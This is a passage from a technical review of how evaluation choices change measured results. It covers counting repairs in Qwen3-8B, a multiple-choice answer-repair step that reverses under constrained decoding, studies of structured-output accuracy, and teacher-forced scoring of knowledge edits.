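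The size of the loss also varies between Garcia's tests:

| Generation test | No fix | Digit-row repair | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, 15-token limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Harmonized table | 7.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 |
| Five-seed sweep, 8-token limit | 25.5% | 0.0% | −25.5 |
| Chat-format "generation bridge" | 17.0% | 25.7% | +8.7 |

The last row comes from a single run of 300 prompts, and Garcia says little about how it was scored. If it does measure generation, the repair can help generation, and the reversal disappears in that setting. The unmodified model's scores span an even wider range, from 0.1% in a larger run with a 15-token limit to 38.8% in an early run with an 8-token limit.

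The length limit can't explain that range. Greedy decoding produces the same first eight tokens whether the limit is eight or fifteen. With a parser that takes the first number, a longer limit gives the model more chances to produce a number and should almost never lower the score. The prompts or the parser must have changed as well. The parser is a plausible candidate because Garcia's error categories for the 15-token run include "digit not first", and the unmodified model never put a digit first in the five-seed sweep.

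The reversal between the repair and no fix is therefore real in the sweep, but the 25.5 points are not a general estimate of the harm. If the grader had required the digit to come first, the unmodified model would have scored almost nothing, so the repair could not have lowered its score by much.

### Where to put the adapter

Garcia compared adapter locations to prove that queries and values were the right part of the network to adapt, but writes that the comparison "showed the opposite". The feed-forward adapter scored 96.0%, against 63.5% for the query and value adapter. Garcia considered reworking the paper but kept recommending the query and value adapter, arguing that both fixes work and that only this one, which has the better logit-lens rank, is "mechanistically interpretable".

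That makes the query and value adapter worth studying, but it is hardly a reason for a developer who wants correct counts to choose that adapter over one that scored 32 points higher.

One run per adapter is not enough to rank them. The adapter on queries alone scored 67.0% and the one on values alone scored 68.0%, both above the 63.5% for the adapter on both, even though the combined adapter can represent anything that either can alone. Differences of a few points are therefore probably noise or a result of incomplete training. The 63.5% is also well below the 94.5% to 97.0% that query and value adapters reached in Garcia's other runs on animal counting.

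Garcia lists the query-only adapter at 0.13 million parameters, which is the size of a rank-16 adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-8B. Adapting all 36 layers would need 4.7 million. Either the figure is a count per layer or this test adapted only one layer. Adapting only one layer could explain some of the low scores.

The feed-forward adapter probably had more trainable parameters too. Qwen3-8B's feed-forward layers have an inner width of 12,288, so adapting all three feed-forward matrices at rank 16 takes about 3.7 times as many parameters as adapting queries and values. A matched test would give each location the same number of parameters and repeat each run several times. It would also need restricted scores to show whether the best location depends on the protocol.

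### Other accounts of why models miscount

Independent studies from 2026 disagree about which part of the model to fix, and it is hard to judge between them without knowing how each group scored its answers. In an ICML paper, Sunnam and colleagues recommend correcting the output matrix. They report that a small adapter there restores single-digit counting accuracy "by up to 80%" across six models while updating about 0.001% of the parameters.

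In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000 parameters. Garcia tried something similar with an adapter of about 66,000 parameters on the digit rows, which scored 95.2% in the older restricted set-up. A smaller adapter on the same rows, trained and scored over the full vocabulary on other prompts, reached 59.8%. Sunnam and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether they restricted answers to digits. If they did, their result agrees with Garcia's restricted scores and leaves open whether the fix works in free text. If their models wrote freely, the result would be direct evidence against Garcia's view that generation needs a fix earlier in the model.

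In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) attribute letter-counting errors to the last layers. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as correct answers, and took the top token over the whole vocabulary as the model's answer. The base models scored close to 33%, which is chance. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was.

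Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on Garcia's animal passages under full-vocabulary scoring because other tokens scored higher than the digits. That problem seems to be largely absent here, probably because the prompts end where a number belongs, as in "The number of p's in apple is". The models do produce a digit, but usually the wrong one. Datta and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%. They did not test a fix, so their evidence supports looking at the late layers but does not show that changing them would improve the score.

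Venkatesh tried changing a late layer, and the apparent success depends on the measure. The models counted repeated words in a list, using greedy decoding. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the suspect block's output moved the gap between the correct and wrong logits in the right direction at all six list lengths tested, but the model's answer was right at only one. Replacing the block's output with its average on lists of distinct words gave the right answer at three of the six. In the 1B model, removing the corresponding block never corrected a wrong answer, and it changed a correct 8 into a 7.

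For the 3B model, changing the prompt worked better than either edit. When Venkatesh separated ten repeated words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, the model counted them correctly. Any comparison of fixes for this failure would have to use the same separator throughout, since the separator alone can determine whether the model miscounts.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many identical items in a row each of 205 models could count before most of its answers were wrong. They scored a written reply as correct only if the count was exact. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. To test whether the answer's format mattered, they also asked for it in words or as separated digits. Across seven model configurations, the limit with words ranged from 0.80 to 1.28 times the limit with ordinary numerals,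 with a median of 1.00.

Dai and Fan also edited the internal states of six open models. Moving the last token's state along the direction a probe used to read the count almost never changed the answer. Garcia's account predicts this at the final layer, where the output head's digit rows barely respond to that direction. Shifting the same quantity across the item positions in the middle layers did change the answer in three of the models, which favours intervening earlier in the network. Beyond a model's limit, however, they found no layer from which they could read the exact count, so repairing the output head would be of little use there.

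*When Can Transformers Count to n?* gives a theoretical account that places the problem earlier in the process. It argues that exact counting becomes numerically unstable when a model's vocabulary is larger than the dimension of its internal state, because the representations of different tokens interfere with one another. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary is about 37 times its internal dimension, yet Garcia's probes still recovered counts up to 9 almost perfectly. This interference is therefore unlikely to explain errors on such small numbers, though it could matter more for longer lists.

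Ait Hou and colleagues argue against looking for a single cause of counting errors. They gave seven chat models the same 1,300 prompts asking for the length of a list, decoded greedily, and took the first integer in each reply as the answer. When the length was odd, Qwen models and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma often answered with a nearby even number, while Llama tended to undercount.

A fix found in one model did not carry over to another with the same symptom. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 32B but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. An early trial on eight Gemma examples had suggested about 69%. Even in Qwen, Ait Hou and colleagues report that the edit fixed 84 answers and broke 182. A developer who tested it only on the model's known errors would have missed the broken answers and adopted a change that made the model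 worse.

Asking the model to list the items before giving the total worked far better, with Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B reaching 98% to 100% on lists of 10 to 15 words. But writing out intermediate steps does not help with every kind of counting. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest the difference arises because a model can match a note such as "4. cherry" to its place in a list of different words but cannot match a running total to one of fifty identical letters.

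## Multiple choice: an answer-repair step that helps until decoding is constrained

The only counting reversal that held up was between using a fix and using none. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that show another reversal of this kind, for multiple-choice questions and with better controls. The paper's fix repairs a small model's answers before a selector chooses among them. It raised accuracy when the model wrote freely and lowered it when the decoder forced answers into the required format.

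### Sampling, repairing and selecting

In the standard set-up, the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 candidate answers to each question, each at most 128 tokens long. The selector picks one from up to eight of these candidates, and a parser reads the answer letter from it. Because of the token limit, a candidate may stop in the middle of its reasoning or never name a letter, and then the parser can't use it even if the reasoning was correct so far.

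The repair step, which Ma and colleagues call Compatibility-Aware Candidate Construction (CACC), leaves the weights of both the model and the selector unchanged. When candidate answers are incomplete, the model writes four more of up to 160 tokens each, using a prompt that asks for a completed answer. Fixed rules then convert answers in the wrong form, such as the text of an option, into the required letter, and remove near-duplicates and stray instructions. The rules do not use the correct answer.

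### Coverage times selection

Ma and colleagues split the final score into two factors:

final accuracy = coverage × selection rate.

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one candidate gives the correct letter. The selection rate is the share of those questions on which the selector picks a correct candidate. The identity is exact as long as the selector can only pick from the candidates, because then it can't be right when every candidate is wrong. The identity has the same form as the single-token one, with coverage in place of restricted accuracy.

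One example comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The correct answer was J. After the repair, three of the eight candidates had no readable letter, three had A, one had J and one had F. Coverage counts this question as a success, but a majority vote picks A.

Larger models also lose correct answers at this stage. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), GLM-5 produced a correct candidate for 88 programming tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 failures, the judging step returned no choice.

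### The four-way comparison

Ma and colleagues tested how the repair combines with constrained decoding by scoring the model with neither, with each alone, and with both. The constrained and unconstrained candidates begin with the same sampled tokens, so differences between them are not due to sampling luck. The selector was another copy of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a small set of separate questions from the same benchmark to judge whether an answer is right. It scored each letter once per question, and all four conditions used that score.

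The test questions were 512 from MMLU-Pro and the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Condition | MMLU-Pro coverage | MMLU-Pro selection rate | MMLU-Pro final | GPQA coverage | GPQA selection rate | GPQA final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 31.45% | 72.05% | 22.66% | 20.71% | 82.93% | 17.17% |
| Repair | 48.83% | 60.00% | 29.30% | 51.01% | 45.54% | 23.23% |
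| Constrained decoding | 62.30% | 48.59% | 30.27% | 75.25% | 39.60% | 29.80% |
| Both | 68.16% | 41.26% | 28.12% | 81.82% | 35.19% | 28.79% |

On MMLU-Pro, the repair raised accuracy by 6.64 points without constrained decoding (34 more correct answers) and lowered it by 2.15 points with constrained decoding (11 fewer). After Holm's correction for the three comparisons Ma and colleagues made, the p-values are 0.0018 and 0.027. The third comparison, constrained decoding against no fix, showed a gain of 7.61 points with a p-value of 0.0022.

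The difference between the repair's two effects is called the interaction:

(28.12 − 30.27) − (29.30 − 22.66) = −8.79 points.

Its 95% confidence interval runs from −12.70 to −4.88. The interaction measures how much the effect of a fix depends on the protocol, and it would be zero if the repair changed the score by the same number of points under both. A reversal also requires the two effects to have opposite signs. For example, a fix whose gain shrinks from 10 points to 1 has an interaction of −9 but still helps under both protocols.

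The evidence that the repair does harm is weaker than the evidence for the interaction. Ma and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose outcome changes. The net loss of 11 and the p-value of 0.027 together imply that the repair broke 16 answers and fixed 5, so the evidence of harm rests on 21 questions.

The GPQA results show the same pattern but are weaker. The repair gained 6.06 points without constrained decoding (p = 0.19) and lost 1.01 with it (p = 0.75), and neither effect is significant. The interaction was −7.07 points, with an interval from −14.14 to 0.00. Constrained decoding alone beat no fix (p = 0.0067).

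The GPQA scores are also low. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so the model with no fix did worse than guessing, and the best score, 29.80%, is not clearly better than chance. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives Qwen3-1.7B a score of 28.6% on the same benchmark with reasoning mode off and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The fixes brought the model back to roughly that score, which suggests that much of the loss they repaired came from the set-up, probably from the short length limit.

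### Why the two gains do not add up

If the repair and constrained decoding solved separate problems, using both should have gained about 14 points on MMLU-Pro. The actual gain was 5.5. The obvious reason is that both recover answers that the parser could not read, and an answer needs recovering only once. Without constrained decoding, the repair raised the number of questions with a correct candidate from 161 to 250. With it, the number rose only from 319 to 349. (That constrained decoding can itself act as a repair is also the finding of Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, where 545 of the 698 refusals it corrected had previously had no readable answer.)

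Overlap of this kind can shrink the repair's gain to zero but can't make it negative, so the loss must come from selection. Because the selector gives a letter the same score in every condition, the repair can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in only two ways. It can add a wrong letter that the selector scores above the correct one, or it can push the correct letter out of the limited set of candidates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the first way in general terms, noting that an imperfect selector may do worse when it has more wrong candidates.

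The two factors show how the balance tipped on MMLU-Pro. Without constrained decoding, the repair raised coverage by 55% and lowered the selection rate by 17%, both as proportions of their earlier values. With constrained decoding, it raised coverage by only 9% but still lowered the selection rate by 15%. The cost stayed about the same while most of the benefit disappeared. To break even in the second case, the repair would have had to raise coverage by about 18%. (GPQA does not show the same steady cost, since the selection rate there fell by 45% and then by 11%.)

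In an earlier comparison on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, with a majority vote as the selector and no constrained decoding, the repair lowered accuracy by 2.69 percentage points. It supplied a correct candidate for 1,620 questions that had lacked one, but the vote selected the correct answer for only 261 of them. On the 4,116 questions that had a correct candidate both before and after the repair, accuracy fell from 57.31% to 47.67%, a loss of about 397 correct answers. Another 784 questions no longer had a correct candidate after the repair, a loss of about 188 more.

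The baseline in that comparison had already gone through the completion part of the repair, as had the baseline for the 0.85-point drop on MMLU-Pro that Ma and colleagues report in their abstract. Both figures therefore measure the effect of the rest of the repair after completion, and they are not directly comparable with the 6.64-point gain over an unrepaired model.

A similar overlap appears with a different fix. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, asked models to review and revise their own answers. Revision seemed to raise the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by 14.5 points on four MMLU subjects. When they used constrained decoding to extract a letter from the same written reasoning, before and after revision, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Most of the original gain had therefore come from giving the model a second chance to produce a readable answer. For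 the 0.8-billion-parameter model, a gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7. On 300 questions, that is a change from six more correct answers to five fewer, which is too small to count as a reversal.

### Coverage and accuracy pick different winners

On MMLU-Pro, the combination of constrained decoding and the repair has the highest coverage of the four conditions, at 68.16%, but ranks third in final accuracy, behind constrained decoding alone and the repair alone. A developer who ranked the conditions by coverage would therefore choose the combination over two more accurate options. On GPQA, the combination also has the highest coverage, but constrained decoding alone has the highest accuracy.

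The top of the accuracy ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. On MMLU-Pro, constrained decoding leads answer repair by 0.98 points, but the interval runs from −2.73 to 4.50, so either could be the better single fix. On GPQA, constrained decoding leads by 6.57 points, with a p-value of 0.041 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

Coverage is an especially generous measure for multiple choice. If each of *k* independent guesses has probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

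1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Eight random guesses would include the correct answer for 90% of four-option questions, which is higher coverage than any condition achieved on GPQA. With ten options, they would include it for 57%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its coverage curves for this reason.

In Ma and colleagues' four-way comparison, raising coverage can also improve accuracy only up to a point. If the candidates included every letter, coverage would be 100%, but the selector would be choosing among all the options, so final accuracy would equal the selector's accuracy when answering the questions itself. That may be why the three conditions with a fix all scored between 28% and 31% on MMLU-Pro even though their coverage ranged from 49% to 68%.

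Selectors that consider how many candidates agree have a different weakness, which is that they are most likely to miss the right answer when only one candidate gives it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that one such selector, given 16 candidates, found the right answer at least 80% of the time when three or more were correct, but less than 8% of the time when only one was. Extra coverage often consists of questions with a single correct candidate. The effect is visible on the maths problems of GSM8K, where Ma and colleagues doubled the number of repaired candidates available to the selector from 8 to 16. Coverage rose from 63.9% to 82.5%, while final accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.0%.

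### One selector and unequal costs

The four-way comparison used one small model, one random seed and one selector for each benchmark, and the choice of selector matters a good deal. Ma and colleagues tried other selectors on their earlier candidates, without constrained decoding. On the 512 MMLU-Pro questions, the repair's effect was −0.78 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, zero with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored the options, and +1.37 points with a 32-billion-parameter judge. None of these differences is significant. On GPQA, the effect was positive with every selector but ranged from 3.03 to 16.67 points.

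The headline result, a rise from 5.6% to 19.2% on GPQA, used a selector trained on GSM8K, whose answers are numbers. With a selector trained on GPQA-style questions, the model scored 17.17% on fresh candidates without any fix. Much of the headline gain may therefore have come from adapting the candidates to a selector that was never trained to judge multiple-choice answers.

The repair also uses more compute, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. At the standard limits, four completions of 160 tokens add 640 tokens to the original 2,048, or 31%, and the selector then has to score the new candidates. Some of the 6.64-point gain might come from the extra sampling. A control that let the unrepaired model generate four more ordinary answers of the same length would show how much. Extra sampling is a poor explanation for the loss under constrained decoding, though, because the repaired model had the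 larger budget there too and still got fewer questions right.

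## Structured output: does forcing a format lower accuracy?

In the previous section, constrained decoding raised a small model's accuracy. Since 2024, however, several research groups have reported that it makes models reason worse. This matters to anyone who connects a model to other software, which usually needs replies in a fixed format. A common one is JSON, which puts each value in a named field, as in {"answer": 42}. A developer can just ask for JSON in the prompt, or can also have the decoder mask every token that would break the format. Each step can change accuracy on its own, and much of the dispute comes from comparisons that changed both at once.

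### From a reported loss to a matched test

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with several ways of getting structured output from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. On reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of four names (Last Letter), accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode (a vendor setting that makes the model reply in JSON) often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

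Part of the reasoning loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt described the expected reply, but in one of the JSON-mode prompts the only instruction was that the model "must use the tool", with no mention of JSON or any field names. Kurt wrote the response, published in November 2024, for .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines.

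Kurt also showed how much the parser affected measured accuracy. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract answers. On one set of their recorded Llama-3-8B replies, that parser gave 57% accuracy, a strict text pattern gave 35%, and a looser set of patterns gave 61%.

Kurt gave Llama-3-8B the same JSON prompt with and without a mask, and the model scored 77% with the mask and 73% without. With a free-text prompt, it scored 68% with the mask and 66% without. Comparing the unmasked JSON score (73%) with the masked free-text score (68%) would have made the mask look harmful. The 4-point gain with the JSON prompt is only six of the test's 150 questions, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result, so the experiment is better evidence against a large loss in accuracy than for a gain.

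Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the tests and confirmed the result for Llama-3-8B but found an exception in GPT-4o-mini. On a task that involves tracking objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened to 26.8 points (92.7% against 65.9%). The prompts also asked for different formats, so these comparisons don't establish whether the mask caused the lower scores.

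*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. It tested six open-weight models on three reasoning benchmarks in four formats, using the same prompts with and without the mask. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered in free text and then reformatted the answer in a second call. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

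Even the 1.6 points depend on the grading. When a reply did not parse, Lee and colleagues searched its text for an answer, and for maths problems they had another model judge the reply. This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but it gives the mask no credit for making replies parse. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so it might well have raised measured accuracy if they had marked invalid outputs wrong.

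### How much instruction tuning seems to help

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, so it is a fix in the sense used here. A developer might measure its benefit under either decoder.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven models and concluded that constrained decoding often helps base models but often hurts instruction-tuned models on tasks that require a written answer. Classification scores changed less. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, enforcing JSON raised the Llama3-8B base model's score from 42.5% to 59.6% and lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 75.1% to 72.7%. Instruction tuning therefore improved the score by 32.6 points without enforced JSON but by only 13.1 with it.

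The results only partly support the first half of that conclusion. On SQuAD, constrained decoding improved the scores of only two of the five base models. It lowered the scores of the other three by 17 to 34 points, and it also lowered the scores of all six tuned models. But on a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, five of the six tuned models did better with constrained decoding.

The main SQuAD comparison also doesn't hold the prompt fixed, because Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each decoder. In a further test, they used the mask with the natural-language prompt, and every base model scored lower than it had without the mask. The base models' gains therefore depended on a new prompt as well as the mask.

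The table gives the change in SQuAD score from instruction tuning, in points, calculated from their results.

| Model | No mask | JSON mask, adapted prompt | JSON mask, natural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +32.6 | +13.1 | +33.8 |
| DeepSeek | −7.7 | +3.6 | +48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −7.8 | −0.9 | +45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +16.4 | +2.2 | +66.3 |
| OLMo-7B | −12.6 | +12.6 | +2.6 |

For DeepSeek and OLMo-7B, tuning lowers the score without the mask and raises it with the mask, whichever prompt the masked model gets. The same reversal occurs for DeepSeek-Coder when the masked model gets the natural prompt. The first and last columns appear to differ only in the mask, so all three reversals hold when the other conditions are matched.

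The grading may still have contributed. Schall and de Melo counted a reply of up to 64 tokens as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. A base model that copies a long stretch of the passage can get credit this way, while a tuned model that answers briefly has fewer chances to include the right answer. Stricter grading might have shown that tuning helped all five models even without a mask.

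### Before and after fine-tuning

Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, compared decoders on five Japanese language tasks and their English counterparts. Constrained decoding generally did better zero-shot, meaning with no examples and no training on the task, but greedy decoding generally did better after fine-tuning on each task. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning had already taught the models the answer format, leaving few format errors for constrained decoding to prevent.

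After fine-tuning, the better decoding method varied by task. On the Japanese tests, constrained decoding still scored higher for eight of the 15 models on logical entailment and nine on common sense, usually by less than a point. Greedy decoding had a clearer advantage on sentence similarity and reading comprehension.

In one zero-shot comparison, constrained decoding hid the entire gain from instruction tuning. On JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test with five options per question, tuning raised LLM-jp-13B's score from 21.7% to 78.3% under greedy decoding. With constrained decoding, both versions scored 20.2%, about what guessing would give. The tuning data included tasks from the same benchmark family, so the 78.3% may overstate the model's general ability, but that doesn't explain why the gain vanished with constrained decoding.

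Sakai and colleagues suggest that tuning raised the probabilities of certain words in a way that suited greedy decoding. It seems at least as likely that the mask didn't fit the model, and it may have blocked the tokens that this model normally uses to write its answer. With the mask, the two versions also had identical scores on a grammar test, and their similarity ratings had zero correlation with the correct ones. Giving the same answer to every question would produce exactly this pattern.

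### Why a mask should not lower the score

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the written reasoning and the expected format must be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must permit the right answer. The proof uses the following quantities:

- x is the prompt, and R is the reasoning that the model has already written.
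- Y is the right answer, a sequence of T tokens.
- P(Y | x, R) is the probability that the unmasked model writes exactly Y after x and R.
- Zₜ is the permitted mass at step t. It is the total probability that the unmasked model gives to all the tokens the mask permits at that step, after the earlier tokens of Y.
- Z is the product of these masses, Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T.

At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by Zₜ so that they add up to 1. Over the whole answer, this gives

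masked probability of Y = P(Y | x, R) ÷ Z.

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so Z is too, and dividing by Z can't lower the probability. It stays the same only if the mask removes nothing the model might have written along the path of the right answer. When the model samples its answer, the probability of Y is the model's expected accuracy on that question.

Suppose the right answer is 42, written as the tokens "4" and "2", and the mask permits only digits. For the first token, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.1 and "The" a probability of 0.4, so the permitted tokens sum to Z₁ = 0.6. After "4", it gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "1" a probability of 0.2 and a full stop a probability of 0.2, so Z₂ = 0.8. The mask raises the probability that the model writes 42 from 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, to 0.30 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8), or 62.5%.

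The proof is about sampling, but most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments used greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the inequality from the single-token identity holds at every step, so a mask that permits the right answer can't change a reply that was already right.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula but reach a more pessimistic view. They point out that a model about to write "The answer is 14" gives an opening brace very little probability. Forcing the brace, quotation marks and field name makes the model continue from text it would rarely write, which can affect its answer. In their example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field. It wrote 27 under the mask, but the correct 14 when it could first write a draft without the mask.

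The two views are compatible, because a mask can make the right answer more likely while raising the probability of a wrong answer by a larger factor. Suppose that in the earlier example "3" is followed by "9" with probability 0.2 and by a full stop otherwise. The mask then raises the probability of the wrong answer, 39, from 2% to 16.7%, a factor of 8.3, while the probability of the right answer, 42, roughly doubles.

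Writing a draft first also changes R, which the proof holds fixed. Reddy and colleagues report that drafting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0% under a JSON constraint. This is a good reason to let a model reason before it writes formatted output, but both scores come from masked decoding, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the mask lowers accuracy.

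### Where the assumptions fail

In the proof, only one exact string counts as correct. If the unmasked model in the earlier example also writes "The answer is 42" with probability 0.35, and the grader accepts it, accuracy is 65% without the mask and 62.5% with it. The model and the mask are the same as before, but the grader now accepts text that the mask forbids.

This happens easily. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers around text that should display as code, and many parsers remove the fence. Nguyen and colleagues marked such replies wrong because their mask would not have permitted them. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh and advise developers to make the mask permit every form the grader accepts.

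A mask can also exclude the right answer. In a small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to answer "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Unfavorable". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. It stayed at 92.6% when the mask allowed the two requested words.

A mask may also permit the right answer only in a spelling that the model handles poorly. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave different similarity ratings for the same two words depending on whether the permitted digits included a leading space, although the two sets of options look the same to a reader. Across the paper's tests, tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%. Each spelling has its own probability and its own Z. The proof compares a mask with no mask, so it doesn't imply that two reasonable masks will give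 the same score.

The other weak point is the fixed reasoning, because a mask applied from the first token can change the reasoning itself. Lee and colleagues saw an extreme case in GPT-5.4 nano, which solved about 89% of competition maths problems in free text. Asking for XML, another structured format, without a mask lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points, but enforcing XML with a mask lowered it by 59. The masked model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of doing the calculation. GPT-5 nano, an older model, had no such collapse.

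Forcing a particular kind of reasoning has mixed effects too. When Nguyen and colleagues made models begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the other three models they tested improved slightly.

### The matched experiments

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested ten on the problems and used the eleventh, Qwen3-32B, to extract answers in a two-pass method. The main tests were GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names.

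The paper distinguishes two kinds of mask. A format constraint enforces the JSON structure but permits any text as the answer. A validity constraint also enforces what the developer knows about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters.

No constrained score on these three tests was lower than its unconstrained counterpart, but the gains varied widely. When models had to write the whole reply in JSON, constraining the output raised Gemma2-9B's GSM8K score from 0% to 86.7%. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies had parsed, so the 0% is almost no evidence about its arithmetic. On Last Letter, a format constraint alone raised Qwen3.5-9B from 23.1% to 86.7% and left Qwen3-8B at 75.6%, which moved Qwen3.5-9B from behind Qwen3-8B to ahead of it.

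Validity constraints helped more consistently. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter with a method that reasons in free text and ends in JSON. Constraining the format did not change that score, but also requiring a four-letter answer raised it to 71.0%. In one reply, the reasoning correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but the final answer was "aaday". With the four-letter rule, the answer became "aady".

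### A harmless mask can still change the winner

The formula shows how a mask can reorder two fixes without lowering either score. Suppose fix A gives the right answer a probability of 50% and never strays from the format, so its Z is 1 and the mask changes nothing. Fix B is the model from the earlier example, which goes from 30% to 62.5%. Fix A wins without the mask and fix B wins with it. For a single question, the order flips when

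(Z of A ÷ Z of B) > (unmasked probability for A ÷ unmasked probability for B).

On a whole benchmark, each question has its own Z, so the comparison has to use the average masked probability for each fix.

Nguyen and colleagues' tables contain a reversal of this kind, between two methods that separate reasoning from formatting. In both, the model first reasons in free text. In the one-pass method it then adds a JSON answer itself, while in the two-pass method Qwen3-32B converts its output to JSON. Nguyen and colleagues tested nine models with both methods. The table gives the models' average scores, calculated from the published results. The masked columns show results with both a format constraint and a validity constraint.

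| Task | One-pass, no mask | Two-pass, no mask | One-pass, mask | Two-pass, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Last Letter, four names | 61.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| Last Letter, eight names | 29.3% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 37.8% |

Adding the mask changes which method scores higher on all three tests, from the two-pass method to the one-pass method. The one-pass method's masked lead is under a point on both letter tasks, where it scores higher for only five of the nine models. Its lead is more consistent on GSM8K, where it scores higher for all nine models with the mask, compared with one model without it.

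The reversal is real for these graders, but on GSM8K the validity constraint helped mainly by changing answers such as "28.00" to "28", the form the exact-match grader required. A parser that compared numbers by value would have accepted those answers without any mask.

The mask in the one-pass method also seems to give a model a second attempt after a badly formed answer. The mask switches on when the model tries to end its reply, or after 600 tokens, and the decoder then has the model write a JSON answer. In the six models with published counts, constrained replies were 6 to 12 tokens longer on average. A similar second chance inflated the gain from self-revision in the previous section. A control that let the unmasked model restate its answer would show how much of the one-pass method's improvement comes from the mask.

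## Knowledge editing: success measured with the correct answer fed in

Researchers who edit facts into models have often tested whether a model knows the correct answer by feeding it that answer token by token, which helps the model far more than a mask does.

Knowledge editing changes a model so that it states a new fact, without retraining it. Many methods alter a small share of the weights, while others leave the weights alone and store the new facts in an added memory. The main test is reliability, which is whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.

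### Scoring an edit token by token

Teacher forcing is originally a training technique, in which a model learns to predict each token of a text from the correct tokens before it. To score an edit this way, the evaluator takes the question x and the new answer, a sequence of T tokens y₁ to y_T. At step t, the model receives x and the correct tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁, and the evaluator checks whether its top token is yₜ. Then

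teacher-forced score = number of positions where the top token is correct ÷ T.

In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens and has to decide when to stop.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as the new answer. If the edit fails, the model's top first token might be "Carnegie". Teacher forcing marks this wrong but then supplies "Massachusetts", after which almost any model will predict "Institute", "of" and "Technology", whatever the question was. If each word is one token, the failed edit scores 75%. If the model generated the answer freely, it would continue "Carnegie Mellon University" and get no tokens right.

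Suppose the edit worked, but the model keeps repeating "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". It scores 100% under teacher forcing, because the evaluation covers only the first four tokens. A grader who reads the whole reply may mark it wrong.

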